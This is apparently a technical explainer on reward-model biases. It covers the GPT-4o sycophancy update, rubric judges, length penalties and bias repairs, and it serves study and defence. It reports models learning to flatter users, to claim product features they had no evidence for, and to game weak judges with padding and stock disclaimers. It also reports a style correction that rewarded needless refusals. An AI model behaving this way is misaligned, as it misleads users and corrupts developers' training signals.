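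Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a possible remedy. They showed people AI answers to science and math problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. The last column follows from the accuracy figures in the paper:

| What people saw | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted |
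|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer with an argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer with arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

A one-sided argument made people more willing to accept both right and wrong answers. With arguments on both sides, they accepted more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. Each group had only 25 people, so the differences for wrong answers could easily be due to chance. Asking raters to read an objection before they approve an explanation still seems worth trying.

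Higher approval after training is weak evidence that explanations have improved. Better evidence would come from people who know the subject and have time to check the steps.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened in ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

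The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked helpful on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company thought the user ratings probably contributed, because they can favor agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

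A new signal can weaken an old one even if nobody reduces the old one's weight. If the main signal is the whole reward, best-of-16 raises it by 1.77 standard deviations. If the developer adds an unrelated signal that varies just as much, the main signal rises by only 1.77 / √2 = 1.25. OpenAI did not publish the weights it used, so this example shows only how such an effect can arise.

The tests before release missed the problem for different reasons:

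- The standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy.
- A small trial with real users also looked good. One of its measures was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the trial partly measured what the new reward encouraged.
- Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

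On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behavior as a reason to block a release, even when user trials look good.

### What to track during training

A developer can catch many of these changes by measuring the same features throughout training. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. For specific, mechanistic and safe answers, a useful panel would be:

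| Feature | How to measure it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Median number of words for each type of question | Answers grow without containing more true claims |
| Stated confidence | Average confidence on right answers and on wrong ones | Confidence rises on wrong answers |
| Checkable claims per 100 words | Count the claims that someone could look up | The count falls, or rises while fewer of the claims are true |
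| Share of those claims that are true | Check a random sample against sources | The share falls |
| Warnings by risk level | Compare risky and harmless versions of the same question | Warnings become more common or less common on both |
| Agreement with the user | Ask the same question with a right opinion and with a wrong one | The model agrees more often with the wrong opinion |

The developer should measure the panel before training and then at regular intervals, using a few hundred prompts held out of training. Checking 300 claims is enough to estimate a true share of 90% to within about 3 or 4 percentage points. Neither the reward model nor hurried raters should do the checking, because they may have the same weakness that the policy has learned to exploit.

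The rows are most useful when read together. Suppose a model's answers contain 4 checkable claims per 100 words before training, of which 90% are true, and 8 after training, of which 70% are true. True claims have risen from 3.6 to 5.6 per 100 words, so the answers are more informative. But false claims have risen sixfold, from 0.4 to 2.4, which would be a bad trade for medical advice.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, found an extreme case of this in small Llama models that they had trained to satisfy users in a simulated shop. They asked for a product with a certain feature and varied what the model knew about the cheapest option:

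| What the model knew | Said the product had the feature, before training | Said the product had the feature, after training |
|---|---|---|
| The product had the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacked the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Each situation was equally common, so the share of these positive claims supported by the model's information fell from 73% to 39%. A count of specific claims would have suggested that the model was becoming more helpful. The researchers' estimates of what the model believed changed much less than its claims did, so the drop seems to have come more from the model no longer reporting what it knew than from it losing that knowledge.

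A panel can't include a feature that nobody has thought of. For example, ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the release of GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality that users could select. Answers with this personality made up only 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". During training, the word also became more common in answers without the personality, although the reward applied only to answers with it.

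OpenAI found the cause by comparing answers to the same training task with and without "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the personality reward gave higher scores to answers with these words. Developers can look for such habits before users complain. They can list the words and phrases that have become much more common since training began, then check whether the reward model gives higher scores to answers that contain them.

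## Correcting a biased reward model and checking that the bias has not moved

A developer who finds a surface proxy in a reward model can change the model's training data, activations or output score. Each of these changes can reduce the bias it targets. But a policy trained on the corrected reward may exploit a different proxy, and tests on fixed answers can't rule this out.

### Retraining on new pairs

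Bharadwaj and colleagues repaired reward models by training them on new comparisons in which the answer with the unwanted feature loses. For jargon, the steps were:

1. Label both answers in each of the original training pairs as having jargon or not.
2. Keep pairs in which neither answer has jargon.
3. Have GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer with jargon.
4. Train the reward model to score the original winner above the rewritten loser.

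This method, counterfactual data augmentation, needs little data. The researchers used 500 to 1,000 examples per feature. They then repeated their test on matched pairs, measuring how often the reward models chose the answer with the feature (skew) and how often they disagreed with the human majority (miscalibration):

| Feature | Change in skew (percentage points) | Change in miscalibration (percentage points) | 95% interval for miscalibration |
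|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.8 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.1 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Only the improvements for vagueness and jargon are clearly larger than chance would explain. Even after the repair, the models disagreed with people on more than a quarter of the vagueness pairs. The models chose the longer answer less often, but they hardly got better at picking the long answers that people liked.

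The small increases for sycophancy and structure could be chance, but the repair may also have caused them. Before it, the reward models scored structured answers higher about as often as people preferred them, and sycophantic answers higher less often than people did. Training the models to penalize these features moved them away from people's choices. A developer should therefore compare a reward model's skew with the human skew before deciding whether to correct it.

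In the new pairs, GPT-4o added jargon to answers that had already lost their comparisons, so the reward model can often rank the pairs correctly from those answers' other flaws. Pairing each winning answer with a jargon-filled version of itself would isolate the effect of jargon better. The researchers also used the same rewriting instructions for the training and test pairs, so the models may have partly learned to recognize GPT-4o's way of adding jargon.

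One training set can reduce several biases. With 500 pairs each for length, jargon and vagueness, miscalibration fell by 3.6, 15.1 and 17.9 points, respectively. The reductions for length and jargon were close to those from correcting each bias separately. The average score on RewardBench, a general benchmark for reward models, fell by only about 0.9%.

### Reweighting the existing pairs

A developer can also keep the same comparisons and change how much each one counts. *Patterning in Practice* did this for a reward model built on Gemma 2 9B, using 74,508 comparisons and the RM-Bench benchmark. In RM-Bench's "easy" comparisons, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in its "hard" ones, the wrong answer does. The method has four steps:

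1. Train a reward model in the usual way.
2. Make many copies of it with slightly different parameters that still fit the training data well.
3. For each training pair, check whether the copies that fit it better also do better on the hard comparisons and worse on the easy ones.
4. Give such pairs more weight, give pairs with the opposite pattern less, and retrain.

The researchers aimed for worse results on the easy comparisons because a model that relies on style does better there than it should. Some pairs ended up with a negative weight, so the researchers swapped the winner and the loser in those pairs.

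They tried a simple target, which set one goal for each level of difficulty, and a detailed one, which set separate goals for five types of question. The table shows accuracy, averaged over five training runs:

| | Original weights | Simple target | Detailed target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (correct answer more elaborate) | 87.6% | 73.6% | 82.0% |
| Normal (same style) | 70.6% | 69.1% | 71.2% |
| Hard (wrong answer more elaborate) | 42.4% | 56.6% | 52.6% |
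| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% | 68.6% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% | 73.1% |

With the simple target, accuracy rose on hard comparisons and fell by almost the same amount on easy ones. It barely changed when the styles matched, so the model relied less on style but did not get better at recognizing correct answers.

The simple target also cut accuracy on easy comparisons for harmless requests from 96.3% to 52.2%, so the reward model could hardly tell a good answer from a needless refusal. The researchers traced much of this drop to 2,112 training pairs in which a short refusal had lost to an answer at least twice as long. These pairs teach a model not to refuse unnecessarily, but they also favor length, so the method had cut their average weight to 0.27. The weight was negative in 27.3% of them, so training rewarded the refusal. When the researchers set all these weights back to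 1 and retrained, the drop in accuracy shrank from 44.1 points to 13.3, and the gain on hard comparisons remained.

Correcting for style had therefore biased the reward model toward refusing. The researchers could find and partly fix this bias because RM-Bench tests harmless requests separately. The detailed target avoided most of the damage but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points.

Calculating the weights took a lot of computation, about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 chips, although the same weights also worked for other sizes of Gemma 2. They raised accuracy on hard comparisons by 16.0 points for the 2B model and 13.6 for the 27B model, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure success, and consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

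### Removing a direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues repair a reward model without retraining it. Just before its last layer, a reward model represents the prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, its activations. To find the part that represents hedging, the researchers collect the activations for about 500 questions or more, once with a hedged answer and once with the same answer stated plainly. They subtract the plain average from the hedged average and rescale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p. The repair then removes that direction from the activations, h, of every new answer:

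repaired h = h − α × (p · h) × p

The dot product p · h measures how far the activations point in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of this to remove. Suppose h has only two numbers, (2, 1), and p is (0.6, 0.8). Then p · h is 2, and with α = 1 the repaired activations are (0.8, −0.6). Their dot product with p is 0, so they have no component left in the hedging direction.

This cut the average accuracy lost when a correct answer was hedged from 22.6 points to about zero. The models also began to score hedges on right and wrong answers differently. On the MMLU exam questions, Skywork-Llama-8B had scored the plain version of a correct answer above the hedged one almost every time. After the repair, it did so 65.4% of the time when it had ranked the unhedged answers correctly and 33.7% of the time when it had not.

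The same method, using short and long correct solutions to math problems, corrected length biases in both directions. The AllenAI model had penalized long solutions, and its accuracy when the correct solution was long rose from 56.2% to 75.5%. DeBERTa had favored long solutions, and its accuracy in the same case fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, about the same as when the correct solution was short. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point with either correction.

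Removing a direction completely can work less well than removing part of it. For the AllenAI model, removing the directions for stated confidence at half strength raised the correlation between the confidence it preferred and its correctness from 0.27 to 0.33, but removing them fully lowered it to 0.10.

The method failed on sycophancy. The researchers added the user's own suggested answer to each question and removed the direction for agreeing with the user. A good repair would reduce agreement with wrong suggestions and keep agreement with right ones. Instead, it often reduced both:

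| Reward model and questions | Agreed with a wrong suggestion, before and after | Agreed with a right suggestion, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, MMLU | 50.0%, 36.2% | 82.6%, 37.2% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B, BigBench | 36.5%, 16.0% | 57.0%, 16.8% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B, math | 75.6%, 88.7% | 96.3%, 27.6% |

The middle column covers questions that the reward model got right without a suggestion, and the last column covers those it got wrong. In the last row, the repair made the model agree with wrong suggestions more often.

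The two kinds of agreement look similar inside the model. A simple classifier that used the activations to distinguish them scored between 0.49 and 0.77, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Necessary and unnecessary warnings might overlap in the same way, since they often use the same words. If so, removing a general "warning" direction could remove the reward for both.

### Subtracting the effect of length

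The simplest repairs change only the score. One of them, which needs no human labels, fits a smooth curve to the scores of many answers plotted against their lengths, then subtracts the curve's value at that length from each score. If 100-word answers score 3 on average and 300-word answers score 5, a 300-word answer with a score of 6 ends up with 1 and a 100-word answer with a score of 4.5 ends up with 1.5, so the shorter answer now ranks higher.

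A length penalty is simpler still:

new reward = reward − λ × number of tokens / 100

The developer chooses λ. With λ = 8, each extra 100 tokens costs 8 points.

Lamparth and colleagues trained policies with this penalty to see what else would change. They started from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, used Skywork-Llama-8B as the reward model and trained for 600 steps, with four runs for each of three values of λ (0, 4 and 8). These are the averages with no penalty and with the strongest one:

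| | No penalty | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (factual questions without answer choices) | 56% | 41% |

Answers became 17% shorter, as intended. But the policy also became more confident and much less accurate on TriviaQA, and its confidence predicted less reliably whether it was right. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the level of the starting model, so the penalty caused the change. Accuracy on MMLU, which is multiple choice, did not change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have concluded that the repair had worked.

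Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Removing one surface proxy from the reward pushes the policy onto another.

The bias was likely to shift toward confident answers, because hedges add words. The phrase "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" takes about nine tokens, so with λ = 8 its length lowers the reward by about 0.7 points. Skywork-Llama-8B already gave hedged answers lower scores, so dropping a hedge raised the reward in two ways.

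This explanation is plausible, and it could be tested by exempting hedges from the length penalty and checking whether confidence still rises. It doesn't account for the fall in accuracy, since removing a hedge doesn't make a right answer wrong. Perhaps the policy also cut sentences in which it would have worked out the answer. That would matter less when it only has to choose an answer from a list.

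A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts about personal conflicts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Answers that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the post. But sycophancy did not change significantly in the training run.

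### Six possible outcomes

To classify a repair, Lamparth and colleagues compare a policy trained on the repaired reward with one trained on the original. They ask whether true quality changed and whether any surface proxy changed other than the one the developer targeted:

| True quality | Other proxies stay the same | Another proxy changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with side effects |
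| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The length penalty produced harmful substitution. Overcorrection can happen because the repair was too strong, or because the feature carried real information about quality.

The outcome can also depend on the data the developer used to fit the correction. For example, length may correlate with sycophancy in comparisons labeled by an AI judge but not in those labeled by people, so corrections fitted to the two sets may work differently.

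### Why scores on fixed answers can't identify the outcome

A benchmark for reward models contains prewritten answers. Training uses answers that the starting policy tends to write, and length may correlate with different features in those answers than in the benchmark's.

Suppose, for example, that true quality is accuracy alone, but the reward is accuracy plus confidence plus length, each measured in standard deviations. The repair removes length. If the features follow bell curves and β = 1, the best policy raises each feature's average by that feature's covariance with the reward. Removing length from the reward therefore changes each average by minus that feature's correlation with length among the starting policy's answers.

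The following table applies the same repair to five starting policies:

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.4 | −0.3 | +0.4 | +0.3 | Success with side effects |
| −0.4 | +0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |
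| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No effect |

Length falls by one standard deviation in every row. A negative correlation between length and confidence could come from hedges, which make an answer both longer and less confident. The correlation between length and accuracy could be positive or negative, because one policy may use extra words to work out the answer while another makes more mistakes as its answers get longer.

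Suppose the developer tests the repaired reward model on a benchmark. The benchmark's answers are the same in every row, as are their scores before the repair and their scores after it. Any result calculated from these answers and scores, such as ranking accuracy, a win rate or the correlation between score and length, must also be the same in every row, so the developer can't use the benchmark to tell which row they are in.

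Lamparth and colleagues prove this for every measure based only on fixed answers, even if the developer knows the true quality of each one. Adding more questions or features to the benchmark doesn't help. They also prove that measuring true quality and the other proxies in both trained policies' answers is enough to identify the outcome.

Benchmarks that only rank answers also don't measure the gaps between scores, which a repair can change without changing the order. When Fein and colleagues removed the hedging direction from Skywork-Qwen-8B, its accuracy on RewardBench 2 went from 85.4% to 86.0%, but the average gap between its scores for good and bad answers shrank from 10.68 to 7.64. With the same β, the repaired model would train a policy less strongly, roughly as if the developer had raised β by 40%. Some of the change in the trained policy could come from this weaker training rather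 than from removing the bias.

Lamparth and colleagues point to a 2024 study in which training with the reward model that scored highest on RewardBench produced the weakest policy.

### Testing published repairs again

The curve-fitting correction for length nearly removed the correlation between length and score when answers to all prompts were pooled, but not the correlation among answers to the same prompt. This shows that a correction can pass its own test and still fail to remove the bias.

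To see how this affects the answers that a reward model picks, Fein and colleagues re-tested the correction on five reward models. Each model chose the best of 64 answers to a prompt, with no repair, with the length direction removed and with the fitted curve subtracted. The last two columns show how often the repaired model's choices beat the original model's, according to an AI judge and after controlling for length:

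| Reward model | Math accuracy, no repair | Math accuracy, direction removed | Math accuracy, curve subtracted | Win rate, direction removed | Win rate, curve subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 32.8% | 36.4% | 32.3% | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 71.5% | 71.3% | 67.9% | 46.2% | 48.7% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 68.3% | 68.5% | 68.3% | 51.5% | 50.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 71.9% | 71.9% | 71.3% | 51.7% | 48.2% |
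| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 65.8% | 65.7% | 66.2% | 51.8% | 51.2% |

Subtracting the curve lowered the AllenAI model's math accuracy by 3.6 points and made its general answers slightly worse, as it did for Skywork-Qwen-8B. Removing the direction worked better overall. For the AllenAI model, it moved the within-prompt correlation between length and score from −0.06 to −0.01, but it also made general answers worse. The re-test didn't measure confidence or other proxies, so these failures could be overcorrection or harmful substitution.

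Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published works on repairing biases in preference training. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting, counting the results of the re-test. Twelve others reported better quality in the policy's answers but did not track enough other proxies to rule out side effects. The remaining 13 did not measure the quality of the policy's answers. None of the 30 reported enough to certify success, and none measured the policy's confidence, even though many targeted length.

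### How much weight the result can bear

The training run used one small policy and one reward model, so it shows that substitution can happen but not how often. A larger model might keep its accuracy when it writes shorter answers, and a weaker penalty might do less harm.

Scores on fixed answers can still be useful evidence, although the proof shows that they can't provide certainty. The proof constructs starting policies that lead to different outcomes. Real starting policies may be more alike, in which case a repair that worked for several of them would probably work for the next. A reward model that no longer scores vague answers above specific ones on matched pairs is a better candidate for training than one that still does.

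Measuring the trained policy doesn't give certainty either. The developer has to choose which features to track, and the bias could move to a feature they left out. Averages can also hide a change. If confidence rises on wrong answers and falls on right ones, the average can stay the same while the policy becomes more misleading.

The hardest requirement to meet is a measure of true quality. TriviaQA provides one for short factual answers, but no similar answer key shows whether an explanation gives the real mechanism or a warning fits the risk. The developer has to have experts check a sample of answers instead, which makes the comparison slower and less precise.

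### A checklist for a repair

Lamparth and colleagues recommend most of the following checks, and the other repairs suggest the rest:

1. Compare the reward model's choices with people's on matched pairs. If they already agree about a feature, leave it alone.
2. Before the repair, list the proxies that the bias might move to. Include at least length, confidence and sycophancy. For a length repair, add explanations and warnings, because these also cost words.
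3. Measure the bias among answers to the same prompt, not only across all prompts.
4. Record the standard deviation of the scores on a fixed set of answers before and after the repair. If it changes, adjust β or rescale the scores so that both rewards push equally hard.
5. Train one policy on the original reward and one on the repaired reward, from the same starting model. If that costs too much, use best-of-N with both rewards.
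6. Compare the two policies on every listed proxy and on true quality, using a judge or answer key that is independent of the reward. With 200 factual questions, a fall from 56% to 41% would usually be large enough to detect.
7. Repeat the comparison with a second starting policy from a different model family, since the same repair can help one policy and harm another.
8. If quality falls, try the repair at a quarter, half and three-quarters of its strength. If one of these beats no repair, the full repair was too strong. If none does, the repair is probably removing real information about quality, and the developer needs a different method.
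9. Fit the repair again on comparisons from a different source, such as human instead of AI labels, and check whether the outcome changes.
10. Report which features were measured, and claim only that the bias did not move to any of those.

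## Rewarding the qualities by name, with written criteria

Developers who use a single preference score have to work out afterward what it rewards. They can instead write down the qualities they want and reward an answer for each one it has. They can then read what is being rewarded, but a policy can still learn to meet the written criteria with answers that aren't good.

### From attribute scores to rubrics

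Developers began by asking people for several judgments of each answer. In 2023, researchers using a method called fine-grained feedback asked people to mark irrelevant, false and missing information separately, then trained a reward model for each. Nvidia's HelpSteer dataset, from the same year, has separate scores for each answer's helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A developer who doesn't want to reward length can give verbosity a weight of zero. But a correctness score of 3 out of 4 doesn't show which statement was wrong, and the same five attributes are used for every request, whether it's a question about kidneys or a request for a poem.

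A rubric is more specific. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish a constitution, whose principles apply to every prompt, from a rubric, whose criteria depend on the prompt. A rubric for the lisinopril question can mention diuretics by name. Another language model, the judge, reads the answer and decides which criteria it meets. The reward is usually a weighted sum:

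reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Some rubrics also list unwanted behavior with negative weights, which lower the numerator but are left out of the denominator. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes an alternative in which the judge reads the whole list and gives the answer one overall score.

Here is a made-up rubric for the lisinopril question, with two answers. The short answer gives the full warning and little else, while the long one covers more but leaves out diuretics.

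| Criterion | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names sudden kidney failure as the danger | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Says that taking a diuretic raises the risk | 20 | Yes | No |
| Recommends checking with a doctor or pharmacist | 20 | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends the lowest dose that works | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests acetaminophen | 10 | No | Yes |
| Warns about stomach bleeding | 10 | No | Yes |
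| Says that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril's effect | 10 | No | Yes |
| **Weighted sum** | 100 | 70 | 80 |

The long answer wins, although it leaves out the fact that matters most to a user who takes a water pill.

In training, the policy usually writes several answers to each prompt, often eight, and the algorithm makes those that score above the group's average more probable. If all the answers score the same, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

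Much of the evidence comes from medicine, where OpenAI's HealthBench is a test with 5,000 conversations. Physicians wrote two kinds of criteria for it. Example-specific criteria each apply to one conversation and mostly list what a good answer should contain. The 34 consensus criteria each apply to many conversations and cover whether the answer suits the user, for instance whether it states an emergency referral clearly.

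### What judges give credit for

A rubric is only as good as the judge that applies it. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using either a weak judge or a strong one. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but played no part in training. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected:

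| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel on the starting model's medical answers | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credits that the panel rejected, medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| New credits that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |
| HealthBench score at the start, at its peak and at step 450 | 21.4, 29.3, 27.7 | 21.4, 31.9, 31.6 |

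Before training, the weak judge wrongly credited only 10.3% of all the medical criteria. (The figures in the table use a different denominator.) The policy then learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, and most of the new credits were wrong. A developer who had seen only the 10.3% figure would hardly have expected this.

The panel makes mistakes too. The strong judge was about as accurate as the panel members when measured against medical experts' labels, so some of the credits the panel rejected may have been correct. The weak judge scored only about 4 points out of 100 lower on the same labels.

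The researchers had language models sort 53,447 of these wrong credits by type. Two of the types are especially relevant to specific and mechanistic answers:

- **The reason is missing (16.6% of cases).** The answer makes the required claim without the required explanation. A criterion might ask why a diuretic raises the risk, and the judge accepts "be careful if you take a diuretic".
- **The answer is only on topic (21.1%).** The judge accepts a mention of the subject instead of the precise claim. A criterion might ask for lisinopril's effect on the vessels leading out of the kidney's filters, and the judge accepts "lisinopril affects blood flow in the kidney".

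The most common type of mistake, at 32.9%, was giving credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes as the weak one, but in nearly the same proportions, so a better judge still makes every type of mistake, but less often.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested judges more directly. The researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 remove everything the criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When the researchers removed only generic statements instead, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively.

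In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as met.

### Why judges with and without the rubric chose opposite models

Even a judge that makes no mistakes can reward worse answers if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare answers from before and after the model was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when it judged without them.

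The panel rated answers without the rubrics, scoring several qualities from 1 to 7. Training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. Answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The contents of the rubrics help explain the disagreement. The researchers had a language model classify 12,956 criteria:

| What the criterion checks | Share of total weight | Met before training | Met after training |
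|---|---|---|---|
| States a particular fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists several items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Includes a safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a certain style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Makes no false statements | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something unwanted | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

About 90% of the criteria's weight rewards an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewards it for leaving something out, so adding a sentence can earn points and rarely loses any. Safety disclaimers rose the most. The researchers' example is a stock warning to consult a healthcare provider before doing anything, which the policy learned much faster than it learned to state particular facts.

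These changes happened together, but the figures don't establish what caused the decline. The instructions for judging without a rubric also told the panel to look for padding and to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long one with several errors, so the panel may have penalized length more than some users would. The trained model's overall rating fell less on HealthBench's prompts, by 0.24 points compared with 1.02 on the first set, and its answers there grew to only 3,444 characters.

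### Better coverage and worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on medical rubrics, combining the criteria in a weighted sum. They then measured coverage by the score on HealthBench's example-specific criteria, which resemble those used in training, and appropriateness by the score on its consensus criteria.

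Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, so the training would have looked successful on that measure alone, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat of the training, most of the fall came early, with appropriateness dropping from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps.

The full text of one test prompt is "My baby has a fever." Two consensus criteria apply to it. The first requires the answer to recommend seeking care with suitable urgency, without burying that recommendation in a long or indirect answer. The second requires the model to ask for the information needed to tell whether this is an emergency, or to say what to do in each likely case. The trained model's answer was 10,890 characters long and met neither criterion.

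The size of the fall depends heavily on the judge. The figures above come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which agreed with physicians about as much as physicians agreed with each other. With a judge from the same family as the one used in training, the score fell only 8 points, from 78.0 to 69.8. GPT-5.6-luna's scores were much lower, but they also fell by more than half, from 33.7 to 14.4.

The researchers also showed that they could have found the problem before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and measured how the reward changed, on a scale of 100 points:

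- Naming an item from the rubric, without saying anything useful about it, gained 7.3 points.
- Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test gained 0.3.
- Deleting the key piece of advice cost 0.9.
- Rewording the answer without changing its meaning gained 1.1.

Removing the key advice barely changed the reward, since rewording alone had an effect of about the same size. If the effects add up, an answer that loses its key advice and gains one name scores about 6 points higher. Part of the reason is that in a rubric with 30 equally weighted criteria, each is worth about 3 points. A reminder to drink water therefore earns as much as the right decision about an emergency, and it is much easier to learn.

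### Making a group of criteria count together

The proposed repair, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, and a group counts only if the answer meets all of its criteria. In the lisinopril example, the first three criteria could form a group about the danger, worth 60 points, and the other four a group of further advice, worth 40:

| | Danger (60) | Further advice (40) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
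| Short answer, weighted sum | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Long answer, weighted sum | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Short answer, grouped | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Long answer, grouped | 0 | 40 | 40 |

The short answer now scores higher. The long answer gets no credit for naming kidney failure and recommending a doctor, because it doesn't say that diuretics raise the risk.

Grouping also makes the value of meeting one criterion depend on how often the policy meets the others. With a weighted sum, mentioning diuretics always adds 20 points. With groups, it adds, on average, 60 points multiplied by the chance that the answer meets the other two criteria. If the policy meets each of them 90% of the time, independently, that is 60 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 48.6 points. If it meets each only 20% of the time, that is 2.4 points, so a policy that rarely gets close to completing a group has little to learn from. When the researchers put all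 the criteria into a single group, about two-thirds of the sets of eight answers tied.

Each group in ProRubric also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's points if the answer makes a specified error, such as presenting an emergency as non-urgent, whatever else it contains. With these clauses, naming an item in the edit test raised the score by only 2.2 points, and adding a needless test lowered it by 5.8. Deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 2.2, so the clauses left that weakness mostly unfixed.

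The following results are for Qwen3-4B:

| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 26.6 | 54.1 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 | 6,800 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 33.8 | 34.9 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 | 10,700 |
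| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 | 9,800 |
| Weighted sum, with a penalty for drift (β = 0.01) | 27.7 | 27.9 | 12,300 |
| ProRubric, with the same penalty | 30.5 | 48.0 | 4,900 |

Changing only how the criteria are added up recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, which is good evidence that the weighted sum contributes to the problem. But groups may not be essential, since having the judge read the whole list and give one score worked just as well in medicine, without any rewriting.

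The researchers conclude that length is not the cause, because appropriateness hardly improved when they halved the length limit. But answers under the lower limit were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so the experiment doesn't rule length out. In the last row of the table, the answers are much shorter and their appropriateness is much better.

### Does better coverage have to make answers less appropriate?

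On appropriateness, ProRubric's 36.8 is still far below the untrained model's 54.1. The researchers call this a trade-off. They say the untrained model does well because it gives conservative answers, which miss most of the requirements, and that covering more requirements lowers appropriateness somewhat.

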